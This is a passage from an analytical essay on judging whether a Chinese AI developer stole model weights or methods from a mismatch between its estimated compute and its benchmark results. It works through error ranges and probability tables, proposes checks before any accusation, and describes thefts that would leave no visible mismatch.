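Suppose analysts estimate that a company used 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, but its benchmark scores match those of models trained with four times as many. They think their estimate of compute could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and their estimate of the company's efficiency by a factor of two. Without theft, the mismatch is

apparent gap = (true compute ÷ estimated compute) × (true efficiency ÷ assumed efficiency)

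If both estimates are too low by as much as the analysts allow, the gap is 3 × 2, or sixfold, which is more than enough. Smaller errors would also be enough. For example, the gap would be 2 × 2, or fourfold, if the company rented as many chips abroad as the analysts had counted at home and its methods were seven months ahead of what they assumed.

This shows that a fourfold gap is possible without theft, but not how likely it is. To estimate that, treat the two ranges as 90 percent ranges, so that the truth falls outside each of them one time in ten. Suppose also that the errors are independent, and that they follow a bell curve when measured as multiples. Both estimates will rarely be far too low at once, so the combined range is narrower than sixfold:

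ln *F* = √((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²), which gives *F* ≈ 3.7

A fourfold gap is therefore just outside the 90 percent range. The table shows how the chance of such a gap changes as the analysts include more sources of error.

| What the analysts allow for | Chance of a gap of fourfold or more without theft |
|---|---|
| Twofold error in efficiency only | 0.05 percent |
| Threefold error in compute as well | 4 percent |
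| An estimate of compute that is typically too low by a factor of 1.5 | 11 percent |
| Twofold error in reading the benchmarks as well | 14 percent |

The third row applies if the analysts counted only legal imports and Chinese-made chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, so the true total would be 1.5 times such a count. Applying this national figure to one company is crude, but it is better than assuming the company has no smuggled chips.

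If a thief would show such a gap half the time, the evidence multiplies the odds of theft by about 1,000 in the first row and by less than 4 in the last. Most of the difference comes from treating the compute estimate as exact in the first row.

Analysts are also likely to pick out the most surprising company from a group. If they follow ten developers that have stolen nothing, and the errors are independent, the last row implies a 77 percent chance that at least one will show a fourfold gap and look suspicious.

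A tenfold gap would be much stronger evidence, because under the last row's assumptions an honest developer would show a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. The calculation leaves out developers that start from another developer's published weights, so an investigator would need to rule out that explanation first.

### Checks before an accusation

Anyone who infers theft from a shortage of compute should publish the full range of the compute estimate and calculate the gap at both ends. In the example, the fourfold gap becomes twelvefold if the company had a third of the estimated compute, and only 1.3-fold if it had three times the estimate. Ordinary differences in efficiency could easily explain a 1.3-fold gap. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is a good example to follow, because it gives a 90 percent range and explains which assumptions produce it. The largest uncertainty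 in that estimate is how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS (2025) attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of resources at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the chip rules.

Publishing the range and the method also helps readers spot bias. Gordin describes how the US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, favoured an early date for the Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, favoured a late one. Both could find data to support their view. In AI, a company that sells chips has a reason to play down smuggling, and a developer that wants stricter export controls has a reason to emphasise theft.

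When evidence of purchases conflicts with the compute estimate, analysts should recheck the estimate before they suspect theft. Americans faced a similar conflict at Bitterfeld and trusted the wrong figure. Customs records now give similar reasons for caution. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian figure alone could attribute progress made with unrecorded chips to stolen technology.

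Even careful compute estimates need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put the Chinese share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its count and corrected an accounting error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, more than its median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

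Comparing separate estimates can reveal some mistakes. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted the supply of chips, including smuggled chips and rented Western compute, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute Chinese companies needed and reached 2.8 million. They did not share their figures until both had finished. The colleague warned that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happened to match.

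Analysts also need to avoid circular reasoning. When a developer does not report its training compute, Epoch AI may estimate it partly by comparison with typical training runs, and may assume the type of chip from the institution and the year. These methods are reasonable for a large database, but a company under export controls may be using chips that nobody expects it to have. Analysts also cannot use an estimate based on typical runs to show that a particular company's result was unusual for its compute.

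Investigators should write down what each explanation predicts before they examine the model closely. Otherwise they can treat almost any similarity as a sign of copying. The table gives predictions for the hypothetical model.

| Explanation | What investigators should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Nearly identical weights, or the same rare mistakes; a large transfer of files from the victim |
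| Distillation | Heavy use of the victim's service before training ended; the largest gains on the kinds of question the company had asked |
| Stolen methods | The victim's code or documents in the company's possession; later models that also need less compute than expected |
| More compute than estimated | Purchases, rental contracts or electricity use above the estimate |
| Better methods of its own | Techniques that save other developers a similar amount of compute |

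These predictions should also include dates. A developer cannot have copied a model before that model existed, so investigators should record the latest possible date for the copying. Doing so would have exposed the problem with dates in the American government's advisory on DeepSeek.

The last check is to look for direct evidence before accusing anyone. If the suspicion is distillation, the supposed victim can search its own records for heavy or coordinated use. If the suspicion is stolen weights, it can look for unusual file transfers and ask who had access. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights. A company that limits this access will have fewer people to question and fewer log entries to review.

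Theft can occur even if the logs show no sign of it. AI Frontiers describes how the most capable government spy agencies could recruit employees or tamper with hardware, which might leave no ordinary record of a download. Investigators who find no trace of theft should say that the question is open and not treat a mismatch between resources and results as a substitute for the missing evidence.

### Thieves who leave no mismatch

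Looking for surprising results also misses many thefts. Suppose a company's own methods are half as efficient as analysts assume, and stolen methods double its efficiency. Its model will then perform exactly as predicted, so its performance will give nobody a reason to suspect theft. A company with many chips can hide a theft even more easily, because observers already expect good results from it.

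Theft can also escape notice if the thief is slow to use what was stolen. If efficiency improves threefold a year, honest developers gain a factor of four in about 15 months. A company that stole a fourfold advantage but took that long to release a model would look ordinary. Similarly, if the Soviet project had run into trouble and tested its first bomb in mid-1953, its progress would have seemed consistent with its resources, even though Fuchs would have handed over the same papers. A company that checks its access logs only after a rival surprises it will miss such thefts.
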